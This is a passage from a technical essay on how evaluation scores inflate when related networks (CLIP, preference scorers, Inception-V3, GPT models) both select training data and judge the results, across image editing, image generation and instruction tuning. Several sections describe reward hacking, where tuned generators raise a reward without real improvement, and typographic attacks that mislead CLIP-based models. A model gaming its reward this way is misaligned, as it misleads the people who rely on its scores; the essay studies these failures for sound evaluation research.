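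The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Raters who didn't know which editor had made which image would compare the outputs of the filtered and unfiltered editors, judging whether each one followed the instruction and left the rest of the image alone. With the CLIP scores and the ratings both expressed as win rates, the inflation would be the gain from filtering measured by CLIP minus the gain measured by the raters. Measuring home advantage as well would require training a third editor on pairs chosen by an unrelated image network, then scoring all three editors with both CLIP and that network. Brooks and colleagues list the evaluation of instruction-based editing as an open question.

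Editing research still uses CLIP filters. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build datasets for removing, adding and replacing objects. The filters use CLIP to check that an image matches its text and that the images before and after the edit are similar. They also use L1 distance, the average difference in pixel values. This measure has no learned preferences, so it gives a modest independent check on the parts of the image that should stay the same. The survey also lists CLIP similarity as a possible training loss. A team that used CLIP to filter data, train its model and report results would have the same judge at all three stages.

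### Writing inside the image

CLIP's best-documented stable error involves text in images. CLIP gives an image-caption pair a high score if the image contains words from the caption, even when it shows little else that the caption describes.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on the nearly 2 billion images in LAION-2B. About 55% contained writing, and a third of all images shared at least one word with their caption. The researchers then painted over the writing and rescored the images with the same version of CLIP that LAION had used as its filter.

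| Image | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No writing in the image | 0.322 |
| Writing in the image | 0.336 |
| Same images, random areas painted over | 0.326 |
| Same images, writing painted over | 0.297 |

Painting over the text in the images lowered the CLIP score by 0.038, while painting over random areas lowered it by 0.010, so most of the drop comes from losing the text. Since LAION-2B's cut-off was a score of 0.28, some of these pairs probably got into the dataset because of the text in their images.

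Models trained on the filtered data may also pick up this preference. Lin and colleagues showed images of plain words on a blank background to OpenAI's CLIP and to OpenCLIP, which other researchers trained on LAION-2B. OpenCLIP responded more strongly, although raw scores from two networks aren't strictly comparable. In a more direct test, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on pairs whose captions repeated the writing in the image. These models became good at matching words but lost most of their ability to recognise things they hadn't been trained to label.

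In image editing, this error could affect both the filtering and the scoring. If the instruction is "make it a grocery store", an image pair whose only change is a sign reading "grocery store" could pass the filter. An editor that learnt from such pairs to add signs could then score well on directional similarity.

CLIP models can still be misled by text that appears in an image. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an early demonstration in which a handwritten label made CLIP classify an object as whatever the label said. It also cites a benmark of 99 vision-language models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 26% when misleading text appeared in the scene. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026) found the same problem in five CLIP variants. Suppressing the parts of the network that carry information about written text improved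 accuracy on such images by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. A developer could therefore reduce this error in a CLIP judge, but would have to take a deliberate step to do so.

### Word order, relations and small visual differences

CLIP is also weak at telling who does what to whom. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes Winoground, a test with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Each caption fits only one of the images, and CLIP-style models score only slightly above chance at matching them.

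Recent results on a test called ARO are no better. In its relation task, a model must choose between a correct caption and one with the two objects swapped, so guessing gives 50%. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports 51.8% for a small OpenAI CLIP model, 53.3% for a larger one and 46.3% for SigLIP, a later Google network of the same kind. On another test, SugarCrepe, SigLIP scored 5 to 14 points higher than the small CLIP model at judging objects and their attributes, but about the same on relations. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) tested word order by giving the larger CLIP model an original caption and four scrambled versions. The model picked the original 46.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing.

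These are new tests of older networks, so encoders released in 2025 or 2026 may not all have the same weakness. Changes to training can reduce it. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that a modified training method improved CLIP by 14.4% on ARO's relation task and 21.9% on word order.

CLIP can also represent two images almost identically when they plainly differ. Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, found such pairs by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, a network trained on images without any text. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2. The researchers then wrote simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly.

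Tong and colleagues also gave ten CLIP-type models such pairs with two short descriptions, and counted a pair as correct only if the model matched both images to the right text. The models got between 19.3% and 39.3% of the pairs right. The widely used OpenAI ViT-L/14 model scored lowest, with 53.3% on colour and appearance but only 13.3% on orientation and on position. Larger networks and more training data helped with colour and with the state of objects, but the other seven kinds of difference remained hard for all ten models.

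A high image similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that the images before and after an edit match. An edit could turn the dog around by accident and still pass the filter. Directional similarity can be unreliable when the instruction asks for the dog to turn around, because the two image vectors are almost the same and the small difference between them may have little to do with the dog.

Brooks and colleagues report that InstructPix2Pix struggles to count objects, swap their positions or change the viewpoint, and they show these failures with example images. They attribute the counting and position failures to weaknesses in Stable Diffusion and Prompt-to-Prompt, which may be the whole explanation. Still, a CLIP filter would be poor at finding good training examples for such edits, and a CLIP score would be poor at revealing the failures.

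Two papers improved CLIP's results on the same benchmark. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) trained CLIP on image-editing data and long captions, and *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) brought its image vectors closer to those of DINOv2. Both methods require further training, so a developer who downloads a standard CLIP model doesn't get these improvements.

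### Vision-language models as judges

A developer who distrusts CLIP scores can ask a vision-language model to grade the edits instead. These models combine a language model with an image encoder and can answer questions about a picture. However, most of the open models that Tong and colleagues considered used CLIP as the encoder. Such a judge shares a backbone with the CLIP filter, even though it gives its verdicts in sentences.

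Tong and colleagues tested whether CLIP's weaknesses carry over to LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models built on CLIP encoders. Across the nine kinds of visual difference, CLIP's accuracy correlated with each model's accuracy at above 0.7. These estimates are rough because they rest on only nine points, and the correlations might also arise because some kinds of question are hard for any model, whatever its encoder.

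*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) gives stronger evidence about errors caused by misleading text. It changed only the image encoders of several vision-language models, suppressing the parts that respond to writing. The models then answered questions about images containing misleading text much more accurately, so at least part of their error must have come from the encoder. The same concern applies to scorers fine-tuned from CLIP on human preferences, such as PickScore and HPSv2.

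Newer editing datasets can also link the training data to the judge through a model other than CLIP. According to Zang and colleagues, the developers of Step1X used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, to identify objects to remove or replace. Other software then cut them out and filled in the gap. If a Qwen model graded an editor trained on such data, the same model family would have helped produce both the data and the grades. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL mistakes a stool for a table and the dataset records the edit as "remove the table". The editor may learn to remove stools when asked to remove tables, and a judge that makes the same mistake would approve.

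This tie is looser than the one in InstructPix2Pix because, according to the survey, the model finds objects rather than choosing the best image pairs. The tie would be as close if a model from the same family also filtered the finished pairs. Regrading a sample with a vision-language model from another family would reveal some of the problem, and blind human ratings would reveal more.

### CLIP filtering tested on labelled images

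CLIP can be a useful filter despite these faults. The best evidence comes from DataComp, a competition in which entrants may use CLIP to select data but the organisers don't use it to score the results. Gadre and colleagues collected 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web and fixed the training code and computing budget, so that entrants could change only the data. The organisers' code trains a CLIP-type network from scratch on each entrant's filtered dataset and tests it on 38 tasks, mostly classifying images with known labels. The best known task is ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object.

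At the largest scale, the organisers' own filters gave these results:

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval tasks | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| LAION-2B's rule (English caption, CLIP score above 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, and similar to ImageNet images | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

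The top-30% filter alone added 4.1 points on ImageNet. At a scale one hundredth as large, it raised accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. Random subsets never beat the full pool, so reducing the size of the dataset didn't by itself improve accuracy. The network trained on the best filtered set reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's CLIP of the same size, trained with the same computing budget, so the new network wasn't merely copying the filter.

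ImageNet's labels don't depend on CLIP, so these gains are more clearly real than gains scored with CLIP. But developers can still fit a filter to the tests. The filter in the last row keeps images that resemble ImageNet's training pictures, so its large gain on ImageNet comes partly from selecting more relevant images. To guard against overfitting, the organisers removed near-copies of test images from the pool and kept three test sets secret. The best filter also depends on the test. In the table, LAION's stricter rule did best on retrieval, which means matching images with captions.

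Labelled tests can reveal when a higher CLIP score means worse data. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined 500 LAION pairs by hand and found that in about a fifth of them, only the text in the image matched the caption. To stop such text from raising a pair's score, their filter covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, scores the image again with CLIP and drops the lower-scoring half of the pairs. Training then uses the original images.

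The researchers compared three datasets drawn from 64 million LAION pairs, with the same amount of training for each. A network trained on all the pairs reached 26.3% on ImageNet. One trained on the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores reached 25.7%, and one trained on the half chosen after masking reached 32.5%. Repeating a smaller dataset can't explain the ordinary filter's poor result, because the masked filter kept the same number of pairs. The order was the same with 16 and 32 million pairs. The ordinary filter raised the average CLIP score of the data, so reporting that score would have shown an improvement even though the trained network got slightly worse.

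LAION had already been filtered with CLIP once, which may be why filtering it again did harm. Ordinary CLIP filtering helps on DataComp's unfiltered pool, and Maini and colleagues report that masking adds 6.5 points on ImageNet at the medium scale.

Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, found a remedy that takes less computation. They mirrored each image before scoring it. OpenAI didn't train CLIP on mirrored images, so the network is much worse at reading mirrored writing, but it can still recognize mirrored objects such as dogs. In their tests, the best mirrored-image filter beat the best ordinary one.

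Neither remedy is right for every purpose. *Devil in the Number* (2023) found that a text-masking filter beat ordinary CLIP filtering when it kept 40% or 50% of the data, but did worse when it kept 30%. Some tasks also need images that contain text. When Yu and colleagues added 1.6 million images containing digits to their filtered dataset, accuracy at reading digits rose from 12.2% to 30.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by about a point.

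### Whether a better CLIP model is a better filter

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, found that a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how good its filtered data would be. They filtered the same DataComp pool with many CLIP models and trained a new network on each result. One model whose ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower than that of OpenAI's models was just as good a filter. Yu and colleagues also tried a much larger and more accurate CLIP model as a filter and got no better data.

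How well a CLIP model filtered data depended on the quality of its own training data. Fang and colleagues trained a series of small CLIP models on 10 million image-text pairs each, replacing more and more of a clean collection with raw web data. The models' own accuracy declined steadily, but their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as a small portion of raw data went in, and after that they were only slightly better than no filter. A judge's benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that it can select data, and the only reliable test is to train a model on what it selects.

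The best filter in the paper was trained on 357 million image-text pairs whose captions people had checked. A network trained on the data it selected reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for DataComp's best baseline. Fang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the filter on the training sets of ImageNet and two captioning datasets that are also used as tests. In a smaller experiment, this fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, but raised the average over all 38 tasks only from 55.0% to 56.0%. Accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet also rose, from 50.8% to 54.0%, so the filter hadn't simply fitted one test. Even so, the ImageNet gain overstates the general benefit of fine-tuning.

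### What the filter excludes

A labelled test measures only the skills and subjects it contains. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined what a CLIP filter removes. The researchers applied DataComp's top-30% rule to 12.8 million DataComp image-text pairs and compared how often different kinds of data passed.

Captions in English passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% overall. Other Western languages came next, and websites with non-Western country domains had some of the lowest rates. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity terms. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, by 20 percentage points.

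The filter also widened some existing gaps. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample and examined about 11,000 images with a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. The software makes mistakes, and its labels may not match how people describe themselves. The filtered dataset is less varied, but these differences don't prove that CLIP reacts to the group itself, because some websites have better captions than others.

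A CLIP score can't reveal this loss, because the filter removed the pairs that CLIP scored low. If a developer later uses CLIP to score a generator trained on the filtered data, the kinds of pictures that are rarest in that data will often be ones that CLIP also underrates. A generator that produced them well might still get low scores for them.

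## Image generators scored by networks close to the ones they were tuned with

A plain CLIP score measures how well an image fits its caption, not how much people like it. Developers therefore fine-tuned CLIP and similar networks on human choices between generated images. These *preference scorers* take a prompt and an image and return a number that should be higher for the image people would pick. Developers use them both to tune image generators and to report how good the tuned generators are.

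### What the scorers have in common

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) names the networks behind three popular scorers, and *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers several newer ones. The table combines their lists with the description of the scorer introduced in *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

| Scorer | Underlying network |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP itself, sometimes in the ViT-H/14 design |
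| LAION aesthetic score | CLIP with a small added predictor |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-text network |
| UnifiedReward | LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba |
| DiNa-LRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator |

People who didn't build a scorer can easily mistake which network it is built on. Liu and colleagues say that ImageReward is built on CLIP, but Xu and colleagues chose BLIP after a CLIP version predicted human choices less accurately.

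Suppose a paper reports that a new generator improved on CLIPScore, the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv2. All four are built on CLIP. If the generator has learnt to produce something that CLIP's features overrate, all four scores can rise together, and a fault that those features don't capture can go unpenalised in all of them. Four rising scores are still better evidence than one, since the scorers were trained on different data and for different purposes, but they are weaker evidence than four independent scores would be.

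Scorers can also be trained on the same human ratings. Liu and colleagues trained DiNa-LRM on HPDv3, the preference dataset that came with HPSv3. On test pairs from that dataset, HPSv3 picked the image that people preferred 76% of the time and DiNa-LRM 75%, while the four scorers that Liu and colleagues class as CLIP-based did so 59 to 66% of the time. On ImageReward's test pairs, however, DiNa-LRM reached only 60%, less than any of those four. The newer backbones may explain some of the lead on HPDv3 but not why it disappears on ImageReward's pairs, so each scorer probably learns some of its own raters' preferences.

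Even the best scorer in that comparison, HPSv3, matched human choices only 75% of the time on average over four test sets. In a study by Xu and colleagues, two trained annotators shown the same pair of images chose the same one only about 65% of the time.

### Choosing the best of 64 images

Xu and colleagues ran an early experiment that comes close to measuring inflation. For each prompt they took 64 images and let a scorer choose the best one. They did this with ImageReward, with PickScore and with HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2. Annotators then ranked the chosen images alongside ordinary outputs of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the baseline. ImageReward also scored everything. These are the results for prompts written by real users:

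| Scorer that chose the image | Mean ImageReward score | Human win rate against the baseline | Wins in all human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.11 | – | 399 |
| HPS | 0.63 | 67.2% | 572 |
| PickScore | 0.70 | 72.2% | 620 |
| ImageReward | 1.34 | 73.3% | 676 |

Replacing PickScore with ImageReward as the selector raised the gain over the baseline on ImageReward from 0.60 to 1.23 points, while the human win rate rose by about one percentage point. This is direct interference: ImageReward was both selector and scorer, so its one-off errors contribute to the measured gain along with its lasting preferences.

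ImageReward's score and the human win rate have different units, but the table allows a rough comparison of their gains. Between the HPS and PickScore rows, whose images were chosen without ImageReward, its score rose by 0.08 and the win rate rose by 5 points. Between the PickScore and ImageReward rows, the score rose by 0.63 but the win rate rose by only 1 point. On a second set of prompts, designed to be difficult, the score rose by 0.08 and the win rate by 3.6 points in the first comparison, and by 0.65 and 1.7 points in the second. Most of the extra score on the images ImageReward selected therefore looks like inflation.

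Some of it may not be inflation. The win rate compares each chosen image only with the baseline, and annotators disagree so often that even a much better image may not win far more than three quarters of the time. Over all comparisons, including those between the scorers' choices, ImageReward's images had 9% more wins than PickScore's, so people did see some improvement. The results have no error bars, and they don't include PickScore's ratings of the same images, which the home-advantage formula would need. Those ratings might have favoured PickScore's own choices just as strongly.

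The human comparison may not have been neutral either. Xu and colleagues had trained ImageReward on rankings made under their own guidelines, and people from the same project judged the results. If those guidelines put more weight on some quality than PickScore's raters did, the human comparison would slightly favour ImageReward.

### From choosing images to training on them

In an indirect version of the same experiment, Xu and colleagues used each scorer to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a method they call ReFL. This diffusion generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. ReFL stops at a random point in the last quarter of the 40 steps, predicts the finished image and has the scorer rate it. It then adjusts the generator's weights to raise the rating, while continued training on ordinary pictures keeps the weights from changing too much.

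On real users' prompts, the generator tuned on ImageReward scored 0.61 on ImageReward and the one tuned on PickScore scored 0.46. Their human win rates against the baseline were 58.4% and 56.9%, respectively. The difference in win rate was about the same as in the best-of-64 test, but the difference in ImageReward score was 0.15 instead of 0.63. On the difficult prompts, the PickScore-tuned generator scored slightly higher on ImageReward, 0.49 to 0.48, although people preferred the ImageReward-tuned one. The results fit the expectation that indirect interference distorts scores less than direct interference.

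Repeating the selection can still make a generator much worse. Xu and colleagues also tried RAFT, another team's method, which generates images, keeps the ones with the highest reward and fine-tunes the generator on them. In each round, ImageReward picked the highest-scoring of ten images for each of 10,000 prompts. People preferred the new generator to the original 50% of the time after one round, 31% after two and 21% after three. RAFT's developers had reported improvements in their own tests, and a rival team's version may not show the method at its best. But the steady decline strongly suggests that images chosen by a good scorer are not always safe to train on.

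### Which scores move together

Recent work mostly tunes image generators with reinforcement learning. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Two rewards are common because a program can compute them. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The OCR reward runs text-recognition software on the image and compares the result with the words in the prompt. Developers then test for *reward hacking*, in which the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure, by reporting preference scores that were not used in training.

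Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, compare several such methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, including their own, CRD. The table gives some of their results for generators tuned on the OCR reward. "Guidance" pushes an image more strongly towards its prompt.

| Generator | OCR reward | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score |
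|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 27.99 | 0.279 | 5.39 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 24.08 | 0.196 | 4.89 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 | 20.82 | 24.54 | 0.203 | 5.22 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 22.36 | 28.70 | 0.283 | 5.35 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 28.48 | 0.281 | 5.33 |
| CRD, strong guidance added when sampling | 0.87 | 1.04 | 22.44 | 29.16 | 0.290 | 5.28 |

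The preference scorers detect severe damage. DiffusionNFT and the unguided AWM have the best OCR results in the table and the worst scores on everything else. CLIP is overly sensitive to written text in images, so CLIPScore could have given high scores to pictures dominated by text, but its scores fell along with the others.

Scorers with different backbones can still agree closely. ImageReward, which uses BLIP, and HPSv2.1, from the CLIP-based HPS family, correlate at 0.97 across the 15 generators and settings for which Zhu and colleagues give a full set of scores. Without the two worst generators, the correlation is still 0.93. The scorers may agree because they all detect the same real damage, or because they learned similar preferences from similar images and raters.

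The last two rows are a reason to suspect that the scorers reward similar features. Both rows come from the same trained generator and differ only in guidance. Four scores go up, while OCR accuracy and the aesthetic score go down. Zhu and colleagues also note that AWM with guidance produces over-saturated, stylized pictures, yet four of its five preference and quality scores are higher than the untuned generator's. They made this comparison by eye, without human ratings, so it remains unclear whether people would rate the pictures made with stronger guidance as highly as the scorers do.

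A held-out scorer is also a less reliable check when it is weaker than the reward. Liu and colleagues tuned a generator on either HPSv3 or DiNa-LRM and used PickScore as the held-out "golden" score. PickScore rose with both rewards. They saw no obvious reward hacking early in training, but longer training did lead to it, with unwanted objects and changes of style. PickScore agreed with human choices less often on average (69%) than either reward (75% and 71%), and it comes from the project that collected Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used for tuning. DiNa-LRM also has the same backbone as the generator, so it may fail to detect some of the generator's flaws.

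### What human raters found

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *GDRO* that people disagreed sharply with the OCR reward. The researchers tuned the generator FLUX.1 with their own method, GDRO, and with an existing one, Flow-GRPO. They asked 21 people to pick, from each of 20 sets of four images, the image with the most accurate text, the one that best matched the prompt and the one with the best general quality.

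| Generator | OCR reward | Share of votes, match to prompt | Share of votes, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX.1 | 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier version | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later version | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |

The remaining votes were ties. The generator with the highest reward did worst on both questions. Two versions of Flow-GRPO competed in each set and may have split votes between them, but even their combined share was below the untuned generator's. On text accuracy, 83% of votes called the tuned generators a tie, even though the later version led by 0.08 on the OCR reward.

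Wang and colleagues' examples suggest where that lead came from. The text-recognition software gave an image only 0.5, even though its slanted lettering was correct and a person could read it. Flow-GRPO learnt to make letters large and straight, which the software scores well, and the lettering crowded out the rest of the picture.

UnifiedReward, a scorer with a different backbone, detected only part of the damage. It scored the later version of Flow-GRPO below the untuned generator on prompt match, coherence and style. It scored the earlier version lower on coherence and style but higher on prompt match, even though people preferred the untuned generator on prompt match. When Wang and colleagues tuned on GenEval instead, UnifiedReward's prompt-match score kept rising as the images lost detail. They explain that GenEval prompts name only a few objects and attributes, so an almost flat drawing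 can match them perfectly. Using a judge with a different backbone doesn't help if the prompts don't test the qualities that got worse.

Averaging held-out scores with the reward used to select training images can also hide a problem. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) generated 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts, ranked them with an OCR reward and tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one higher-ranked and one lower-ranked image per prompt. They reported four scores, including the OCR reward, and averaged the percentage changes. The last column below excludes the OCR reward from the average.

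| Method | OCR reward | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward | Average of all four | Average without OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the better images only | +25.4% | +11.1% | +10.5% | +5.3% | +13.1% | +9.0% |
| FlowDPO, weak guidance | +57.6% | −22.2% | −17.3% | −2.0% | +4.0% | −13.8% |
| ThermoDPO, their own method | +47.5% | +3.2% | +9.0% | +4.3% | +16.0% | +5.5% |

The published average includes the score from the judge that selected the training data, and removing that score reverses the ranking of the top two methods. ThermoDPO has the highest published average, but simply training on the better images did better on all three held-out scores, which had no part in the selection. FlowDPO appears to improve on the original generator even though all of its held-out scores fell.

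Han and colleagues added a human check, in which their method generally did well on visual quality and was competitive on text accuracy. One of the paper's authors made all the judgments, which covered 30 prompts. If a method wins 18 of 30 comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 78%. The published protocol doesn't mention hiding which method made each image. A check like this can reveal a collapse, but it can't establish which of two similar methods is better. Han and colleagues also warn that damage is harder to notice when the reward is a scorer like PickScore, because the pictures still look plausible.

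Human ratings can also confirm that tuning on preference scorers worked. Eyring and colleagues kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted only its random starting noise. They took up to 50 steps to raise a weighted sum of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score, with a penalty for noise that became too unusual. In their user studies, people preferred the results almost twice as often as those of SDXL, a popular generator. GenEval scores also improved. Three of the four scorers are based on CLIP, so the mixture is less varied than it looks, but the limits on steps and noise also leave less room to exploit the scorers' errors.

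### When the evaluator rejects good images

The slanted lettering illustrates the opposite error, in which an evaluator marks a good image as a failure. GenEval, a 2023 test, could produce the same error because it relies on an object detector that may not recognise correctly drawn objects in newer generators' pictures.

Such errors would not affect all generators equally. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval after Flow-GRPO training, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.84. The tuned generator may well be better at these narrow tasks, since it was trained on thousands of similar prompts. But training on GenEval can also push a generator towards the kinds of picture the detector recognises, while an untuned generator would keep losing points for any correct images that the detector rejects. The gap between their scores could then overstate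 the difference in ability, even if every image that GenEval accepts from the tuned generator is correct.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Image generation had a related problem before preference scorers existed. Since 2017 the standard measure of a generator has been the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. It uses Inception-V3, a network trained to sort the photographs of ImageNet into classes. The calculation takes three steps:

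1. Inception-V3 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, taken from just before its final classification step.
2. For each set of images, usually 50,000, the evaluator computes the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary and vary together.
3. The distance between the real set (r) and the generated set (g) is

FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(Σᵣ Σ_g)^½)

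Tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature instead of 2,048, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower scores are better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance, though they may still contain very different pictures.

FID compares images using Inception-V3 features that are only one simple calculation away from the network's ImageNet class scores. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of an image affect FID most. For generated portraits, these were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people, so Inception-V3 responds to things such as seat belts and bow ties instead.

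To find out how far such details can lower FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept a generator, StyleGAN2, fixed and changed only which of its images they counted. First they discarded images until Inception-V3 assigned the generated portraits to each ImageNet class as often as the real ones, which lowered FID by 11%. Then they generated 250,000 images, weighted them to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 according to those weights. They measured the Fréchet distance for this sample with Inception-V3 and three other networks: ResNet-50, which is also an ImageNet classifier; SwAV, which learnt from images without class labels; and CLIP, which learnt from images with captions.

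| Images | Inception-V3 (standard FID) | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

Researchers would normally regard a 60% reduction in FID as a breakthrough, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the pictures. The distance fell by about half as much when measured with ResNet-50, which had no part in the selection, because ResNet-50 had learnt the same classes. It fell by much less with SwAV and CLIP. Percentage changes in different feature spaces aren't strictly comparable, and CLIP might respond less to any change, although the CLIP-based distance fell by about 40% in another case where the pictures visibly improved. The selection also produced a misleading improvement in KID, which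 applies a different formula to the same features, so changing the formula without changing the network is not an independent check.

Nobody would choose images this way in practice, but ImageNet features can also get into a generator through its training. A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In Projected FastGAN, the discriminator is built on an ImageNet classifier. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 on faces when the two had similar FIDs. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and StyleGAN2 scored clearly better on the CLIP-based distance. People had also preferred StyleGAN2's faces in an earlier study by Projected FastGAN's own developers. The interference with FID was indirect, since the discriminator used a different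 network from FID, but both networks had learnt ImageNet's classes.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful for spotting failed training runs and for comparing small changes to one system. They advise researchers who use ImageNet networks in training to confirm any gain with features from a network not trained on ImageNet. They suspect that filtering the training images with an ImageNet classifier could cause the same problem.

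A new feature space gives an independent check only while developers keep it out of training. Some developers now train generators to match the features of DINOv2, which are also used as an alternative to Inception-V3's for computing a Fréchet distance. If a generator is both trained and scored with DINOv2, a lower distance could mean better pictures or just a closer match to DINOv2's features. Researchers could distinguish the two with an experiment like the one suggested for InstructPix2Pix, aligning one generator to DINOv2 and another to an unrelated network, then collecting blind human ratings of both.

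## Language models trained on data from, or chosen by, a relative of their judge

Instruction tuning turns a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it on pairs of instructions and answers. Developers of small models often get the answers from a large commercial model, use a second model to pick the best pairs, and use a third to grade the trained model. In much of the published work, all three came from OpenAI. The grader can be related to the model that wrote the answers, the model that selected the pairs, or both. Researchers have measured the effect of a related writer fairly directly, but most of the evidence on a related selector is indirect.

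### Three filters from the GPT family

*AlpaGasus* started from Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples whose answers came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and kept the 9,229 that ChatGPT rated at least 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy. It trained one model on these examples and another on 9,229 random ones. GPT-4 clearly preferred the model trained on the filtered examples, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

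The filtered model also did slightly better on benchmarks with answer keys. It beat the random one on all four tests at both sizes, by an average of 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the lead was one problem at each size. Human raters compared the filtered 13-billion-parameter model only with one trained on all 52,002 examples. The filtered model won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33, so raters did see an improvement, but the result doesn't separate the effect of choosing examples from the effect of using fewer.

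The developers also had Claude 2, an Anthropic model from outside the GPT family, select about 8,000 examples. GPT-4 again preferred the resulting model to one trained on the same number of random examples, so a relationship between selector and judge can't be the whole reason for the gain. Without a second judge, though, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 somewhat overrated the model trained on ChatGPT's selection.

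Deita is a more elaborate filter. Its developers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT gives most examples nearly the same score when it rates them one at a time. They got finer scores as follows:

1. ChatGPT rewrote each of 2,000 instructions five times, making it more complex each time. It also rewrote the answers, making them better each time.
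2. ChatGPT ranked and scored the six versions of each item side by side.
3. Liu and colleagues trained two LLaMA models to predict these scores, one for complexity and one for quality.
4. They multiplied the two predicted scores for each example in a pool of 300,000, then worked down the ranking and skipped examples too similar to ones they had already taken.

The scorers are built on a Meta model but learned their preferences from ChatGPT, so they are a case of inheritance. GPT-4, the reporting judge, scored answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench and compared them with those of a fixed opponent on AlpacaEval. The table shows how the results changed when selected data replaced random data. Each set had 10,000 examples, except Deita's set for Mistral, which had 6,000.

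| Base model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of four answer-key tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 13B | 6.03 → 6.60 | 71.5% → 78.0% | 60.1% → 64.3% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 5.78 → 6.79 | 65.2% → 81.1% | 61.3% → 62.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.89 → 7.22 | 56.9% → 80.8% | 61.7% → 64.9% |

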